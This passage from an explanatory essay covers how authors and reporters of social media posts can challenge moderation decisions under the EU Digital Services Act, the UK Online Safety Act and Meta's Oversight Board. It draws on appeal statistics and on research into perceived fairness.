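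Ines can start a challenge more easily than Mara, because the platform knows who wrote the post and can tell Ines what it has done. It doesn't know that Mara objects, so Mara has to come across the joke, find the reporting form and get a refusal before there is a decision to contest. On many platforms, the process has ended with that refusal. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, point out that appeals serve people a platform has sanctioned, leaving those who flag posts few or no ways to appeal.

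### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives rights to both sides.

- Notices (Article 16). Anyone, with or without an account, can notify a service of content they consider illegal. The service must tell the notifier what it decided and how to challenge the decision.
- Statements of reasons (Article 17). A platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the author which law or rule it broke, what facts the platform relied on, and whether software found the post or made the decision.
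- Internal complaints (Article 20). For at least six months, the author or the notifier can complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the platform may not reach it solely by automated means.
- Out-of-court settlement (Article 21). Either of them can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Its decision does not bind the platform, which must still engage in good faith.

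Small companies are exempt from the last two. The limit on automated review covers only complaints, so a classifier can remove Ines's joke without human review, and a person has to be involved only if she complains. Even then, the person may add little, since people tend to confirm a machine's decision when they see it first. A platform could reduce that risk by showing the reviewer the post and the complaint before the classifier's score.

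The subject's rights are weaker than the list suggests. A notice under Article 16 concerns illegal content, and Ines's joke is almost certainly legal. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If Mara uses the ordinary report button to say that the joke breaks the platform's rules, Article 16 does not oblige the platform to reply. But Article 20 mentions decisions "whether or not to remove" a post, which arguably lets her complain anyway. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body in Dublin, accepts disputes of this kind and judges them against the platform's own policies.

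The European Commission also collects statements of reasons in a public database. Platforms write a statement only when they restrict something, so researchers can use the database to study removals but not abuse that stayed up.

Another weakness is that the Act treats each challenge as a dispute between one person and the platform. If Ines wins out of court, the joke can go back up without anyone being required to hear Mara. The platform may also refuse to take part in a second out-of-court case about the same post on the same grounds, so whoever complains first has an advantage. It would be fairer to show the reviewer both explanations whenever both sides have written in.

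Recent official corrections to the Act fix errors in its translations. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025) corrects the German and Slovenian versions, and the Council's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) corrects the German one. Larger changes would probably wait for an evaluation that covers notices, complaints and out-of-court settlement. The Commission aims to finish it by November 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

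The DSA's enforcement is changing more than its text. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), and Meta has four months to carry them out. Reaching the form for reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Anyone appealing a removal or demotion will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, so Ines could include a screenshot of friends laughing at the joke. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that the changes do not solve the problem of wrongful account suspensions.

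### Britain's law and Meta's Oversight Board

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to take complaints from authors and subjects, at least about illegal content and about posts that a platform removed as illegal. It covers subjects more explicitly than the EU law does, since its "affected persons" include people who do not use the service but are the subject of a post or belong to the group it targets. However, it creates no independent body for individual disputes, and Ofcom, the regulator, does not rule on single posts.

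Meta created and funded the Oversight Board, whose trust also gave Appeals Centre Europe its grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The Board began hearing appeals against removals in 2020 and appeals from people who want a post taken down in 2021. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law, whereas rulings by the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies are not binding. But the Board chooses its cases, and in 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and decided around 50. It can therefore correct a policy, but almost nobody gets a personal remedy from it.

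### How often challenges succeed

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms reversed their decisions, wholly or in part, in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46% at TikTok and under 10% at YouTube, but the reports can't show whether YouTube makes fewer mistakes or is less willing to correct them.

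These totals do not separate authors from people who reported a post, but two smaller sets of figures do. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, and the table uses only the cases in which the Centre's staff saw the post. Automattic's *Report Appeals* gives results for its platform Tumblr in the first half of 2025, and the table leaves out duplicate and invalid appeals.

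| Share of challenges that succeeded | Authors contesting a removal | Reporters contesting a post left up |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, all policies | 52% of nearly 600 | 63% of more than 2,100 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
| Tumblr, internal appeals | 52% of 6,215 | 0 of 2 |

On hate speech, the Appeals Centre sided with reporters much more often than with authors. That fits the audits in which classifiers missed veiled hate, but reporters may also bring stronger cases. Organisations can bring cases too, and one that monitors hate can choose its clearest examples, while an author can only challenge the removal of their own post.

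The value in the last cell of the table is very small because Tumblr ruled 159 of its 161 reporter appeals invalid. Automattic explains that these were typically new reports or new appeals rather than challenges to an earlier decision. Reporters can appeal, but they seem not to know what appeals are for.

Out-of-court bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. Another explanation is that some rulings are made by default. When a platform fails to send the post within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide for the user. It did so in 72% of its 10,285 decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. Users won 88% of all its decisions but 59% of those in which its staff saw the content.

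The Appeals Centre Europe's newest figure, for October 2025 to September 2026, is 74% (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of disputes. Fraud was the largest category from April 2026, and in the earlier report the Appeals Centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave suspected fraud up.

Winning a challenge does not guarantee that a post is restored or removed in time, or at all. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case in the earlier period, and by then few people will read a restored joke and most of the harm from an insult is done. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that posts ended up as another body, User Rights, had recommended 64.9% of the time overall, with TikTok near 90% and Meta around 13%.

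### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts by islanders and 1,000 by mainlanders, and its reviewers get every appeal right.

| | Islander authors | Mainlander authors |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed by mistake | 300 | 100 |
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 30 (one in ten) | 60 (six in ten) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 35 (5% of 700) | 45 (5% of 900) |
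| Appeals that succeed | 30 of 65 (46%) | 60 of 105 (57%) |

An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the platform treats mainlanders worse, although its removals of islanders' posts are three times as likely to be mistakes. Islanders might appeal less because their earlier appeals failed, or because they do not trust the platform to understand their dialect. Changing the appeal form can also change the reversal rate. Once Meta adds its text box, different people will appeal, so the rate may change even if the classifier stays the same.

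Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of complaints and notices from anyone who often submits manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions for complaints at the largest platforms in half a year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube, and only 438 for notices. The reversal rate no longer includes the people suspended from complaining, whether or not their complaints were unfounded.

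The evidence about subjects has larger gaps. If someone mocks islanders in a closed group of mainlanders, islanders may never see it, and then the miss leaves no record. People who do see a post may give up on reporting it. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes forms so long and burdensome that they discourage reports. Users may also learn that reporting achieves little. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* covers a study in which platforms removed about 19% of the antisemitic posts that users had formally flagged and about 18% of those that nobody had flagged.

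People can also misuse reports. Shim and Jhaver note that some coordinate to get a post sanctioned or use flags to pursue a vendetta. If 200 mainlanders report an islanders' support group, the platform receives 200 notices even though there has been no abuse, and the group's ordinary posts may then end up in the next classifier's training data. A sudden burst of reports is a reason for a person to look, but the platform should count it as one post in question, however many people reported it.

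A reversal shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the first decision. If all the reviewers are mainlanders, Mara's complaint about a veiled remark will fail for the same reason Mara's label lost the vote, and the platform will count the failure as proof that it was right. For complaints about posts that demean a group, the platform needs reviewers from that group, or at least a record of how often its members' complaints fail.

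Successful appeals still help engineers find errors. If half of the islanders who win were using the same dialect phrase, the engineers know which posts to collect and relabel. To measure errors, though, the platform has to check a random sample of the posts that nobody challenged. In the example, checking 200 unchallenged removals from each group would find about 58 mistakes against islanders and nine against mainlanders, correctly showing that islanders fare worse. The platform should also check a larger sample of the posts it left up, since nearly all of them will be harmless.

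### Which procedures people find fair

People can lose a case and still think the platform treated them fairly, if they had a say and could see how it reached the decision. Shim and Jhaver tested this with people who flag posts, asking 2,936 American adults to pick one of seven rule-breaking posts and report it through one of 54 versions of a form. Adding a text box raised ratings of how fully people could express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale, though it made the form feel slightly more demanding. Showing the platform's guidelines with examples raised ratings of transparency from 5.15 to 5.44.

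Describing the reviewer as a human rather than a bot made no measurable difference. The EU's requirement of staff supervision may therefore do little to make the process feel fairer, so it has to be justified by better decisions. But participants never learned what happened to their reports, so they would have rated a text box that nobody reads just as highly.

Results for authors are less encouraging. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several forms of appeal against an automated moderation decision in a large online experiment. None made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people disputed the decision but also objected to automation and to the system's inconsistency, and changing the form of appeal can't fix either of those problems.

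Explanations may do more to make a removal seem fair. In 2019, Jhaver and others surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. But the explanations may not have caused this difference, since moderators may have explained the removals that were easiest to defend.

The penalty also matters. Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter to judge invented cases in which a moderator had removed a post (*Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*). For racist or sexist posts, they rated the decision's fairness at about 4.2 out of 5 if the author got a warning and about 3.7 if the author got a permanent ban. For posts about terrorism, they preferred the ban. The participants were only onlookers, but a warning is also much easier to undo than a ban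 when the author turns out to have been right.
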